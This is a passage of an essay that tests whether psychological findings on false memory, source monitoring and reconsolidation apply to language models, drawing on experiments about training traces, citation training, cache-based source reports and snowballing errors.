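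Both philosophers are writing about people who seem to remember something, and a model that supplies a birthday may have no such experience. But Bernecker's theory covers remembered facts as well as events. His test is also easier to apply to a model than to a person, because researchers can rerun a model's training with chosen passages removed, as Liu and colleagues did, but can't rerun a childhood with one event changed.

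The claim about Mars is false but passes the test, so it is not a confabulation. A model trained on a passage with a different leader would presumably give that leader's name instead. A birthplace for one of Zucchet's strangers fails the test because there is no biography to change, so both Robins and Bernecker would have reason to call it a confabulation. In an intermediate case, a model trained on a few documents about a scientist might retain the decade of birth but fill in the wrong year. This would be misremembering in roughly Robins's sense, except that the model would be distorting what it retained from several texts rather than its record of one event.

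The model probably never learned Kalai's birthday. Its three attempts gave dates in three different months, as we would expect if no text about him guided the answer, although a weak memory trace could produce the same result.

Michaelian's criterion divides the cases differently, by how reliable the process is. In one test, the models trained by Gottesman and colleagues correctly answered 66 per cent of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together in Wikipedia, but 7.4 per cent of questions overall. A wrong answer to one of the easier questions could be a slip in a fairly reliable process, while a wrong answer about an obscure subject would be a confabulation, even though both came from the same weights. A model's reliability depends on which questions we group together, and the theory does not determine which grouping to use.

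A wrong answer may also involve no memory error. Baysan (2018), in *Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure*, argues that a mental state can lack a real target event, an accurate match and a causal link without being a confabulation. It could instead be a guess. Quiz contestants who name a date at random have not misremembered anything, and the three birthdays in Kalai's example look rather like such guesses.

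Findings about how memories become distorted might apply to a model's answer only if the answer depends on something the model read about that subject, because otherwise there is nothing to distort. When deciding whether to apply such a finding, this dependence matters more than whether the error is called a false memory.

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) starts from clinical categories instead. In a 1987 study of patients with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often caused by long-term alcohol abuse, Kopelman distinguished two kinds of confabulation. Spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked ones are shorter wrong answers to direct questions. The paper sorts a model's answers into six categories by measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, how much it elaborates, and how far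 its stated confidence departs from its actual confidence. These classifications agreed fairly well with manual labels on fifty examples.

The model, a small one called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was given questions from a trivia test. When it could reason in writing before answering, it attempted every question. It got 17 per cent right and confabulated on 66 per cent, with 29 per cent classed as spontaneous and 37 per cent as provoked. With reasoning switched off, it refused 69 per cent of the questions and got 3 per cent right.

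This is a large change in the same model's behaviour, and accuracy alone would not reveal it. The clinical labels add less. Every answer was a response to a direct question, so some are called spontaneous only because of their style. None of the three measurements takes account of the training text, so a confident answer learned from a mistaken web page could fall into the same category as one the model made up. The typology therefore cannot separate misremembering from confabulation in the philosophers' sense.

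### A trace after a single reading

Defenders of the analogy can reply that training on a text even once leaves a measurable trace. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) followed the design of a 1967 human experiment. Nineteen models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, each trained once on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. Orhan then paired each studied sentence with a new one and counted the model as recognising the studied sentence if it gave it the lower penalty.

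Almost all the models did very well, better than the people tested in 1967. They still did well when the new sentence was a paraphrase of the studied one or differed from it by one word, such as *duty* for *obligation*. After a single exposure, the models even assigned higher probability to strings of random words than to ordinary sentences they had not seen.

Recall was harder, and most models needed three exposures to complete a sentence almost perfectly from its first half. Orhan then trained one of the models on news articles. Its recall of the original sentences dropped steeply over the first ten steps and then declined slowly, but after 100,000 steps it could still recall some of them nearly perfectly. Its recognition of ordinary sentences declined much less.

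This is about as close to an encoding episode as a model gets. The text and the step are known, and the difference afterwards is measurable, so a single event can leave a trace in the weights. But Orhan searched through about 20,000 runs for the settings that gave the best memory. In the ordinary training that Chang and colleagues studied, the gain from an exposure soon began to fade.

The models also did not report having read anything. Orhan compared two penalties from outside, and whether a model can use such a trace to tell where or when it learned something is a separate question. The models could usually tell a studied sentence from one with nearly the same meaning, whereas students at Rice accepted lures about as often as words they had heard. The models therefore did not make the error that would support the analogy. The tasks differ, since choosing within a pair is easier than answering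 yes or no about a single item, but the result does not support the idea that one exposure leaves a model with only the gist.

### Knowledge without its episode

A better reply is to drop the comparison with word-list experiments. Few people can say when they learned that Oslo is the capital of Norway, and most general knowledge seems to be like this. If so, the human counterpart of a hallucination is a wrong answer in a general-knowledge quiz. Both are errors about the world.

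Roediger, one of the researchers the DRM procedure is named after, has also studied such answers. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained information about the real world. After a short delay, the readers took a general-knowledge test and used information from the stories to answer it.

People pick up mistakes in the same way, even about facts they already know. *More than true or false* describes an experiment by Fazio and colleagues in which people answered simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest, and two weeks later read stories containing plausible errors about some of these facts. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that participants repeated errors from the stories on a later test, including on questions they had first answered correctly with the highest confidence. The effect was as large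 for facts they had known as for facts they had not.

Marsh, Balota and Roediger, in *Learning facts from fiction*, gave similar stories to younger adults, older adults and people with very mild or mild Alzheimer's disease. Reading relatively well-known facts in the stories helped all the groups answer questions later. Since Alzheimer's disease usually impairs memory for recent events early on, this suggests that a story can help someone answer a question even if they remember little about reading it. But the stories may mostly have revived facts the patients already knew.

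These experiments resemble training on the Martian passage, since a person reads a false statement and later gives it as a fact. The experiments are therefore a reasonable basis for predictions about models trained on false text, such as whether a model that already knows a fact will resist a false version of it. They are much less useful for understanding answers that no text ever stated.

An existing result seems to test the prediction about prior knowledge. Gottesman and colleagues gave models prompts that stated something false, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then had them complete the same sentence. The models adopted the false answer less often when the subject and the true answer had appeared together in many training steps. Prior knowledge seemed to protect the models, though it had not protected the readers. But the false statement was in the prompt, and it would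 have to be in the training text for the experiment to be comparable to the one with readers.

Patients who confabulate about general knowledge may be a closer match for language models' invented answers. In *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), people judged claims such as that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark. Healthy people sometimes accept this even though they know it was Noah. Patients had more difficulty than healthy people when the wrong name was close in meaning to the right one, whether or not they confabulated. Only those who confabulated also accepted unrelated names unusually often.

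By this standard, a model that confuses Moses with Noah makes an ordinary human error, and a model that accepts an unrelated name behaves more like a confabulating patient. The comparison works only for facts where a wrong answer can be close in meaning to the right one. Moses and Noah are both figures from the Bible, but 3 July is no closer in meaning to Kalai's real birthday than 15 June is. Models also make up arbitrary details like birthdays, which the study of patients does not cover.

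### Which findings about study have a counterpart

Many experiments on human memory change something about how people study and then look at what they remember. Some of these changes have an equivalent in training, while others depend on features of an encoding episode that training lacks:

| What the experimenter changes | Nearest equivalent in training |
|---|---|
| How many times people study an item | How many training texts state the fact |
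| Whether the wording stays the same or varies | Exact copies or paraphrases |
| The time between repetitions | The number of steps between texts that state the fact |
| What people study afterwards | Further training on other text |
| The item's position in a list | When the text occurs in training, but only loosely |
| Seconds per word, or a distracting task during study | None |
| The speaker's voice, the room or the person's mood | None |
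| An instruction to memorise, or a warning about false memories | None in ordinary training |

The evidence is strongest for repetition. In controlled experiments, adding passages about a fact raised the probability the model assigned to it, and the number of documents that mention a fact predicts fairly well whether a model gets it right. So a finding about how repeated study affects people's later errors is at least worth testing on facts stored in models, although the effect may differ.

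Varied wording also has a real counterpart in language models, but the evidence is thinner. In most of Chang's comparisons, models forgot facts somewhat more slowly after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. The benefit of naming things outright on Wikipedia is a correlation, and it has more to do with how clearly a passage states a fact than with how many ways the training text words it.

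The effect of list position on human memory is a poor analogy for language models. People often recall the early items in a list well, but the models that Zucchet and colleagues trained retained little from the earliest biographies because, at that point in training, they had not yet learned to connect facts with names.

The findings with no equivalent in language models depend on a person who can pay more or less attention, or decide how to study. In standard training, a model does the same amount of computation for each token, so it has no equivalent of a student who stops listening. Developers could add a warning to a training document, but the model would learn from it like the rest of the text. At Rice, the instruction not to guess was guidance for taking the test, not part of the material the students had to remember.

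## Check what the model retains about where a fact came from

According to an influential psychological theory, human memories do not come tagged with their sources. The novelist Sloan may therefore be wrong about people in his objection to the analogy, which was that his own knowledge seems to come tagged with its origin and a language model's does not.

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a theory of how people decide whether they saw something, heard about it, dreamed it or imagined it. A later encyclopedia entry by Johnson and Mitchell, also called *Source Monitoring*, explains that a memory does not usually include a label identifying what it is. People infer the source from features of what comes to mind, such as colours, places, emotions and thoughts. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to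 have more traces of the thinking that produced them. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a news story that someone remembers hearing but not seeing, and therefore attributes to the radio rather than television.

The inference can go wrong because the features overlap. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People usually judge quickly, but they can look for more evidence. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. The theory also covers the DRM error, in which people mistake their own thought for a word they heard.

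People can also work out a source without remembering anything about it. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This often works, since content and source are related, but it fails when a newspaper prints something that doesn't fit its politics. According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people seem to store most of their beliefs without noting the source, and to infer it later.

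Sloan's check on the three Ruby methods was therefore probably an inference too. If both people and models have to infer sources, we should compare the evidence available to each.

A source tag is an explicit stored label that says where a piece of information came from. A source trace is any internal state, label or not, that reveals something about the origin. According to Johnson, people have many source traces and few, if any, source tags. Which of these a language model has depends on whether the information is in its weights or in its context.

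### The trace that training leaves in the weights

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether they could tell from a model's internal state when it learned something. They took a Llama model with about a billion weights and trained it further in six stages, each with facts about a different group of famous people. They replaced every name with a random string or a phrase such as "prickly cyan mouse", so the model could not use what it had already learned about the person.

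After the last stage of training, the researchers asked the model questions it had not trained on, such as what one of the invented names meant. They recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes from its weights and input text. They then averaged the activations for each group of names and plotted the averages along a suitable direction. The six groups lined up in the order the model had trained on them.

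They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, on some of the names. For the remaining names, it correctly identified whether they came from the first or the last stage more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the older ones.

The model could also learn to report this information itself. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained in only two stages and gave it extra training to say which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8 per cent of names that had not appeared in this extra training. They do not claim that models use the information in ordinary operation.

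Finally, they trained the six-stage model on all the data mixed together for thirty passes. Nothing in this training distinguished early names from late ones, yet the probe could still tell the first stage from the last about 63 per cent of the time for the random strings and about 60 per cent for the phrases.

This is a source trace, but it mostly reflects how recently and how much the model trained on a name. When the team repeated an early stage at the end, its names moved to the "most recent" end of the line. When they passed through one stage fifteen times instead of five, its names also moved in that direction. So a name that the model met once last week could look much like one that it met many times last month. (The persistence of the order through the mixed training shows that recency is not the whole explanation either, and the team leaves the exact meaning of the direction open.)

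Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether the model retains a link to a particular document. Every name appeared in both stages, but with different questions, so a person's birth date might be in the first and their occupation in the second. The probe had to identify which stage had contained a given question. It was right only about 60 per cent of the time, and after mixed training it did no better than guessing. The longer-lasting trace is therefore tied to the name in general rather than to any one text about it.

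By a rough calculation, this is far from enough to identify a document. If two answers are equally common and equally prone to error, an answer that is right with probability *p* provides 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information. That is 0.53 bits at 90 per cent accuracy, 0.28 at 80 per cent and 0.05 at 63 per cent. Even knowing for certain which of the six stages a name came from would provide only 2.6 bits, while picking out one document among 100,000 requires 16.6 bits.

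Ordinary training may leave even less to recover, because developers usually shuffle the text and a model rarely learns a fact in a single event. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all six groups from the start, their probes did no better than guessing. They suspect that the direction they found already existed in the original model, because it was similar across separate training runs. They suggest that it might reveal something about the order of the original training text, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

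### Putting source tags into the training text

Developers could instead write the tags into the training text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this on a model with 1.1 billion weights. They made 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". After training the model on all the documents, they trained it to answer questions about half of them and cite the identifier, then tested it on questions about the other half.

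The model could rarely cite the test documents when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. Khalifa and colleagues think this is because the model had learned to connect the identifier with the whole document, while each question was about a single fact. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was correct for 47.3 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, the figure was 39.8 per cent.

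The model also had to be trained on several versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. So a model can reproduce a fact reliably and still be poor at citing its source, much as people often remember a fact but not where they learned it.

For a small model choosing among so many documents, 47.3 per cent is a good result, but it came from very simple material in which each fact appeared in only one document. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights on real text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and the wider web, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title at the end of each document helped the models cite passages they could quote, but not facts paraphrased or combined in a question. Putting titles closer to the facts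 helped only slightly.

The team had more success by writing a large amount of extra training text. Some of it named a document and asked about its contents, and some stated facts and then named the documents that supported them. Compared with adding titles alone, this raised the share of correct citations on every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points. Citations were still improving when the extra text reached sixteen times the length of the original. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, gave more correct answers than the Qwen models but cited sources less reliably.

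These models' training text contains source tags, but the weights only make a particular title likely after a particular fact. The model has to reconstruct both the fact and the title, and it can get either one wrong.

Both teams allowed their models to cite only identifiers that existed. This rule prevents invented documents, but a model following it will still attach a real document to an invented birthday. Khalifa and colleagues scored citations only for correct answers, so we cannot tell from their result whether a poor citation would warn a reader that the answer was false.

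A correct citation may not identify where the model learned the fact. For long answers, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim. Their Qwen models had probably read much of Wikipedia, and other pages with the same facts, before the experiment began. A model could have learned a fact from one of those other pages and cited the Wikipedia article because its title fitted. This is much less of a problem in the team's tests with fictional documents, which were written after the models' original training and contained facts with no other source.

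Ordinary models have had no training of this kind. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models made up 86 per cent, or as many as 91.4 per cent, of their references and misattributed between 24 and 46 per cent of the real ones. Current models may do considerably better, but a model that produces more real references is not necessarily better at identifying what it learned from.

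### The trace that answering leaves in the context

A model has much better evidence about things in its context, and some of that evidence is not in the visible text. For each piece of text, every layer of a transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key that attention uses to score relevance and a value that holds the information passed to later pieces. The program saves both in the key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for every new word.

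A word's keys and values depend on the text before it as well as on the word itself. If a model answers "Paris" after reading a sentence about France, the keys and values it caches for "Paris" differ from those it would cache after a sentence about snow. Two conversations can therefore contain the same question and answer but have different internal records of them.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested what determines where a model says its answer came from. They gave four models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, a one-sentence document and then a question. They told the models to follow the document if it was relevant, even if it was wrong, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, a model answered "Tokyo" if the document said "The capital of France is Tokyo" and "Paris" if the document was about snow melting on the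 hills. The team then asked the model whether its answer had come from the context or from its own knowledge.

The model might look back at the document to answer the second question. To test this, the team waited until the model had answered "Tokyo", then deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant sentence. They left the entries for the question and answer unchanged. None of the models' source reports changed, although the models could quote the replacement sentence when asked. In the reverse experiment, the team inserted a document that said "Paris" after a model had answered "Paris" from its own knowledge. This never made the model report that the answer came from the context.

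The team then took pairs of conversations with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one to the other. This time every report changed to match the conversation the entries came from, although the visible words and the document in the receiving conversation stayed the same. With paragraphs from Wikipedia instead of single sentences, between 97.2 and 100 per cent of the reports changed.

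So answering leaves a trace of where the answer came from, and the later report depends on that trace. This is the closest match in a language model to Johnson and colleagues' theory that people judge where a memory came from partly by the traces of the thinking that produced it.

These percentages do not measure how accurate source reports are. The team wanted to see what would change a report, so they kept only the conversations in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected report, usually more than 90 per cent of them. They also used only one wording of the source question and very short documents.

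It is also unclear whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained an answer. The difference matters when the document and the weights both supply "Paris", since a model could then report the context as its source even if it would have given the same answer without it. Afendulev and colleagues found some connection between the trace and actual use. When they shifted the cached values in the relevant direction while the two smaller models were still answering, the answer switched from the document's version to the one in memory in 71 and 51 per cent of cases, and the other way in 85 and 73 per cent. Random shifts usually had little effect, though in one condition they switched 24 per cent of answers.

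The trace would presumably disappear if a program removed the document and reprocessed the rest of the conversation from the beginning, because the new cache entries for "Tokyo" would come from a conversation in which no document mentioned Tokyo. Chatbots that shorten long conversations may do something like this, and they are likely to answer questions about sources worse afterwards. The team did not test this because they kept the original entries throughout.

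### Telling supplied words from generated ones

In a long conversation, a model may also need to distinguish the user's statements from its own earlier ones. Psychologists call the human version of this task reality monitoring, because people must separate what they perceived from what they imagined.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six Gemma and Llama models on pairs of related words drawn from DRM lists. Sometimes the prompt supplied both words and the model had to copy the second. At other times it supplied only the first, and the model had to think of a second. The model then had to say whether it had copied the second word or thought of it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

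When questioned immediately, all six models were right about every word they had generated. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9 to 100 per cent. Many of the errors began when models miscopied the supplied words. In one condition, the smaller of the standard Gemma models replaced 63.2 per cent of them with something else, so the question about those words had no good answer.

In a second experiment, the models worked through ten or twenty pairs before the test began. The pattern reversed, and the models correctly identified the source of 66.4 per cent of supplied words but only 47.6 per cent of the words they had generated. Drawing on Johnson's theory, Ranjan and colleagues suggest that once the models could no longer look at the word they had just written, they had to rely on details of the context, which favour supplied words.

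A tendency to answer "supplied" explains most of the reversal more simply. In the runs without feedback, the models correctly identified 76.3 per cent of the supplied words, but they also called 61.5 per cent of their own words "supplied". Converted to z-scores, these rates are 0.72 and 0.29, a gap of about 0.4. Most of the models could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. One of the larger Gemma models called all of its own words "supplied" in 376 of 400 runs. The exception was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, which had a gap of about 2.0 after ten pairs and 1.6 after twenty.

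People have a similar bias on this kind of task, often mistaking words that they imagined for words that they saw. But people have to rely on memory. Anyone with a transcript of the experiment could get every answer right by looking up who had written each word, and the models had the transcript in their context. They evidently failed to use it. (Another possibility is that some of them no longer had all of it. The team left the maximum length of the context at the default setting of the program that ran the models, and if that was too short, the earliest pairs would have dropped out.)

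The models' confidence ratings were not a reliable guide to which source reports were correct. In the immediate test, models were more confident when they were right. In the delayed test, their average confidence in correct and incorrect answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Telling Llama 3.3 after each answer whether it was right made it slightly better at distinguishing the sources in the shorter test, but it then tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

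Differences between the tests probably explain part of the contrast with the near-perfect control that Afendulev and colleagues achieved. Their conversations were under 300 tokens long and had one question each, and they had removed the runs in which the report was wrong. Ranjan's models had to keep track of many similar items. Johnson and Mitchell list similarity between sources as a cause of human errors, and it may well affect models too. However, the models identified the source almost equally well no matter how closely the two words in a pair were related, although related words are a well-known cause of such errors in people.

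### Detecting the source without asking the model

Researchers can also look directly for a trace of the source in the model's activations. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to classify from these activations whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the context. They trained the probes on cases where only one source was available. For answers from memory, they chose names that the model could recall without help and removed them from a Wikipedia passage. For answers from the context, they chose names that the model could not recall and left them in the passage.

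The best probes scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a simpler one classified 92 to more than 99 per cent of answers correctly on two other question sets. Some of this success may come from the wording of the passages, because a classifier given only the text scored about 0.65. When the team put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the simpler probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex one did little better than guessing. Each probe also works for only one model, and the method works poorly when an answer does not contain a clear name.

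Ordinary questions are often harder to classify than the training cases, because the answer is both stored in the model and stated in the document. In 87.1 per cent of such cases, the probe classified the answer as coming from the context. This could be correct, but there is no independent record of what the model used.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found a way to create such a record. They studied systems that search for documents and cite them in their answers. When an answer and the retrieved passages contained the same value, usually a date, they replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it now gave the false value, and on its weights if it repeated the original.

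Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the classifiable answers came from memory. The rate generally rose with size in the Qwen family, from 1.2 per cent for the smallest model to 13.3 per cent for the largest. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from memory still cited a passage that could not have contained the answer. A common automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at finding these cases.

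The rates depend on how far the new date is from the true one. For a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights, the rate was 4.6 per cent when the team moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when they moved them by more than a century. Some models may therefore have answered from memory because the altered document was implausible. A model that rejects a date two hundred years out might still have relied on the document when it was correct, so these figures do not directly measure how often citations are misleading in normal use.

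Abbas and colleagues also compared ten ways to detect when a model answers from memory, without changing the documents. The best method compared the probability the model gave the disputed word with and without the passages. Given a random answer from memory and a random answer from the passages, it would rank them correctly about 79 per cent of the time. The team considers this too inaccurate to act on, and notes that the method measures what a model had already learned, not what it used to answer.

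Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, based their detector on human reality monitoring. The detector compares a model's activations with and without a document, and uses the difference to judge whether the document was in the model's training text. It scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on the same ranking measure across nine models. The team says the detector cannot certify the source of any single answer, because a model trained on a document may still read it from the prompt.

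We also have reason to doubt that the detector identifies documents a model was trained on. The "unseen" passages came from Wikipedia after February 2018, and the "seen" ones from before March 2017. All nine models came out in 2023 or later and had very probably trained on Wikipedia text from both periods, so the detector may be distinguishing older articles from newer ones. On another collection that was not split by date, it did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the kinds of text in that collection, but we would also expect it if the original result depended on dates.

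### Which advice applies to models

Research on source monitoring has produced a fair amount of practical advice, most of which depends on there being something to go back to. Some of it therefore works for the context and not for the weights:

| Advice for people | When the source may be in the context | When the answer comes from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Make sources easy to tell apart | Label documents and speakers clearly | Only developers can do this, by adding identifiers to the training text |
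| Look for more evidence before deciding | Ask for the exact passage and compare it with the document | The model has no record of a reading to look up, and may make up further details |
| Decide before other material interferes | Ask straight after the answer, while the document is still there | Recent training leaves a stronger trace, but users have no access to it |
| Give more credit to memories with sensory detail | No equivalent | No equivalent |
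| Be suspicious of a source that is merely plausible | Check it against the transcript | This is the main danger |

The experiments support asking early, and a quotation is easy to check, but the advice about the context is partly a matter of judgment because none of the experiments tested whether clearer labels reduce errors. Readers can easily misapply the human rule in the fourth row to models. False memories tend to have less sensory detail than true ones, so detail is some evidence that a person's memory is real. A model can write "I read this in a long magazine profile" as easily as any other sentence, so the same rule doesn't apply to its claims about sources.

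Asking a language model where it learned a fact usually leads to a new inference about where such a fact would be found. If someone had asked the model that gave 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday for its source, it would have had no document identifier to produce, and a trace of how recently it had trained on his name would not point to a website. It could still have named a university page or Wikipedia, based on where birthdays usually appear. The reader who attributes a statement to a left-wing newspaper is also guessing the source from the content.

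A model may correctly infer where it learned a fact. One that says it learned the capital of Norway from encyclopedias and travel writing is almost certainly right, because its training text must have contained plenty of both. But it would probably give the same answer if the encyclopedias had been missing, so the answer is not evidence that they were there. Asking for a document that supports the fact itself is more useful, because the reader can use it to check whether the model has it right, even if nobody can say where the model learned it.

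## Check whether recalling a fact changes what is stored

On a later recognition test, students at Rice accepted more critical lures for lists they had tried to recall than for lists followed by arithmetic. The attempt at recall had a lasting effect on their memory. Many findings about human false memory depend on such an effect, including the idea that repeated questioning hardens a mistake. They can apply to a language model only if answering a question also makes a lasting change in the model.

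Psychologists have two main explanations for how recall affects memory. Some think that recalling a memory makes it changeable for up to a few hours, after which the brain stores it again, possibly altered, a process called reconsolidation. The other explanation is that recalling something is another chance to learn it, so people come to remember whatever they produced, right or wrong.

### Reconsolidation in rats and people

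New memories need time to become stable, and most theories assumed that they then stayed stable. *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, 2000) challenged this assumption with rats that had learned to fear a sound. One or fourteen days later, the researchers played the sound again and then injected the rats' amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. On later tests, the rats behaved as if they had forgotten the danger. The drug had no such effect if the rats had not heard the sound again, or if the researchers waited six hours after the sound before injecting it. They concluded that recall had made the memory unstable and that the brain needed new proteins to store it again.

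Even the rat experiments are in dispute. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021) did not find the expected forgetting. *The standard reconsolidation protocol for auditory fear-conditioning does not account for fear to the test context* offers another explanation for the positive results. A rat that hears the frightening sound in a new box may also learn to fear the box, and the drug may block this new memory instead of damaging the old one. The criticism applies only to experiments of this design, and there is other evidence for reconsolidation.

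Researchers can't inject such drugs into students' brains, so they often try to disturb a recalled memory with new learning. In *Reconsolidation of episodic memories* (Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues, 2007), students learned a set of everyday objects. Two days later, some returned to the same room and described what they had done there, while others went somewhere else and got no reminder. Both groups then learned a second set of objects. After another two days, the reminded students mixed in more objects from the second set when they tried to recall the first, though they recalled about as many of the right objects as the others did. When students were tested straight after learning the second set, the reminder made no difference, which fits the idea that storing a memory again takes time.

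The students may have made these errors because they remembered the objects but not which day they had seen them. In a follow-up, *Episodic memory reconsolidation*, the same group asked people directly where each object came from. People who got no reminder made very few source errors, while those who were reminded misattributed objects from the second set.

*The time window of reconsolidation* (Parks, Mohawk and colleagues, 2022) repeated both original experiments with 132 students and found the same pattern. When the test was delayed, the reminder and no-reminder groups differed by about one standard deviation in how many wrong objects they recalled. When the test was immediate, the difference was about a quarter as large and could easily have been chance.

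Reconsolidation is still not the only explanation. Parks and colleagues acknowledge that students tested on the same day may reject an object because they remember seeing it a few minutes earlier. In *Mechanisms of Memory Updating* (2022), Kiley and Parks found that new material became mixed with old only when people were in the same mood in every session, which suggests that the effect depends on how well conditions at the test match the earlier ones.

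Other well-known results did not hold up. In a 2003 study, people practised tapping a short sequence of digits, such as 41342, on a keyboard. Those who practised it again the next day, just before learning a new sequence, were about 57 per cent less accurate on the old one a day later. *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation* (Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks, 2016) reports four repetitions of this experiment, with 64 people in all, in which accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent on average. Three further experiments in the paper, with sequences like phone numbers and passwords, also found no sign that recall made a memory vulnerable. All these experiments tested sequence learning, so they do not directly contradict the experiments with objects.

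van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, failed to replicate a similar finding about pictures. *Behavioural reconsolidation interference not observed in a within-subjects design* lists six experiments that compared memories with and without a reminder in the same people, none of which found the effect.

*Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation* (Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten, 2022) argues that the theory is now so loosely defined that almost no result could refute it. It cites a review of 168 human studies, none of which met all the proposed criteria for inferring reconsolidation, such as showing that the effect disappears after a long enough delay. But *Controlling unwanted memories*, a recent review, still treats the experiments with objects as support for reconsolidation. The replication makes it likely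 that a reminder can increase this kind of error, but it is much less certain that recall makes the stored memory open to change.

### Recall as another chance to learn

There is better evidence that recalling something correctly helps people remember it. Psychologists call this retrieval practice. In the phone-number and password experiments, Hardwicke and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the right sequence. People who had recalled the sequence before learning a new one scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.49 for those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but it agrees with a large body of earlier research.

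Practising recall can also protect a memory from later material. In *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, people practised recalling their original answers while they studied a list with different answers. When the practice succeeded, they rarely gave answers from the later list by mistake. In an experiment in *Post-retrieval Distortions of Self-Referential Negative Memory*, a reminder alone improved what people retained, but a reminder followed by new material led to the most false recall.

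Some researchers think reconsolidation also explains the benefits of recall, as the title of *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans* indicates. A theory that allows recall to strengthen, weaken or alter a memory is hard to test unless it also predicts which will happen.

Retrieval practice can also strengthen errors. The students at Rice who tried to recall a list became better at recognising its real words, but also more likely to accept its lure. A student who writes the lure *sleep* during recall may later mistake the memory of writing it for a memory of hearing it. This can happen without any change to the original memory, as long as the student retains something from the act of answering.

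### A thousand identical questions

When a model's weights are frozen during use, answering a question does not change what is stored in them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cortex* that models normally work this way, so whatever a model gains from its context may be lost when the context is gone. According to Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, companies overwhelmingly keep their assistants' weights frozen instead of updating them for each user.

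Suppose a frozen model gives 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday with probability 0.3, and someone asks it for the date a thousand times, each time in a new conversation with the same wording and settings. The model should give 3 July about 300 times, and the count would rarely be below 270 or above 330. The date should be about as common in the last hundred answers as in the first hundred, because the model starts from the same weights and prompt every time. A person would probably settle on one date long before the end, if only from remembering the previous answer.

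The individual answers can still differ by chance. Small changes in the prompt, some of them easy to miss, can also shift the probabilities. For example, the program may insert today's date or notes from the user's earlier chats. A company may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. An experimenter who sees the answers change over several weeks should rule out these causes before concluding that the model's memory has changed.

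Frozen weights also make models easier to study than people. Psychologists have to plan their tests carefully because each test gives the participant more practice. Researchers can question a model after every step of training without affecting what it learns next, as long as they do not train it on the answers.

But the output can still affect later answers if the model receives it again later in the conversation, in saved notes, or in further training.

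### When an answer stays in the conversation

When a user sends a new message, the chat program normally gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier answers. If the model has already said that Kalai was born on 3 July, it can copy that date from the conversation instead of producing one from its weights.

The model can also build on the mistake. If it has given Kalai's birthday as 3 July and the user asks for Kalai's star sign, it will very likely answer Cancer, which is right for that date. Had it said 15 June, it would have answered Gemini. Researchers call it snowballing when an early error leads to further false statements that the model might not have made if asked about them separately. Each step can be logical, so the later errors need not involve any further failure of memory.

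Snowballing is probably worst for obscure facts, which are also the facts models most often get wrong. Gottesman and colleagues found that frequent mentions in training partly protected a fact against false prompts. Applying this to a model's own mistakes is an extrapolation, because the researchers wrote the false prompts.

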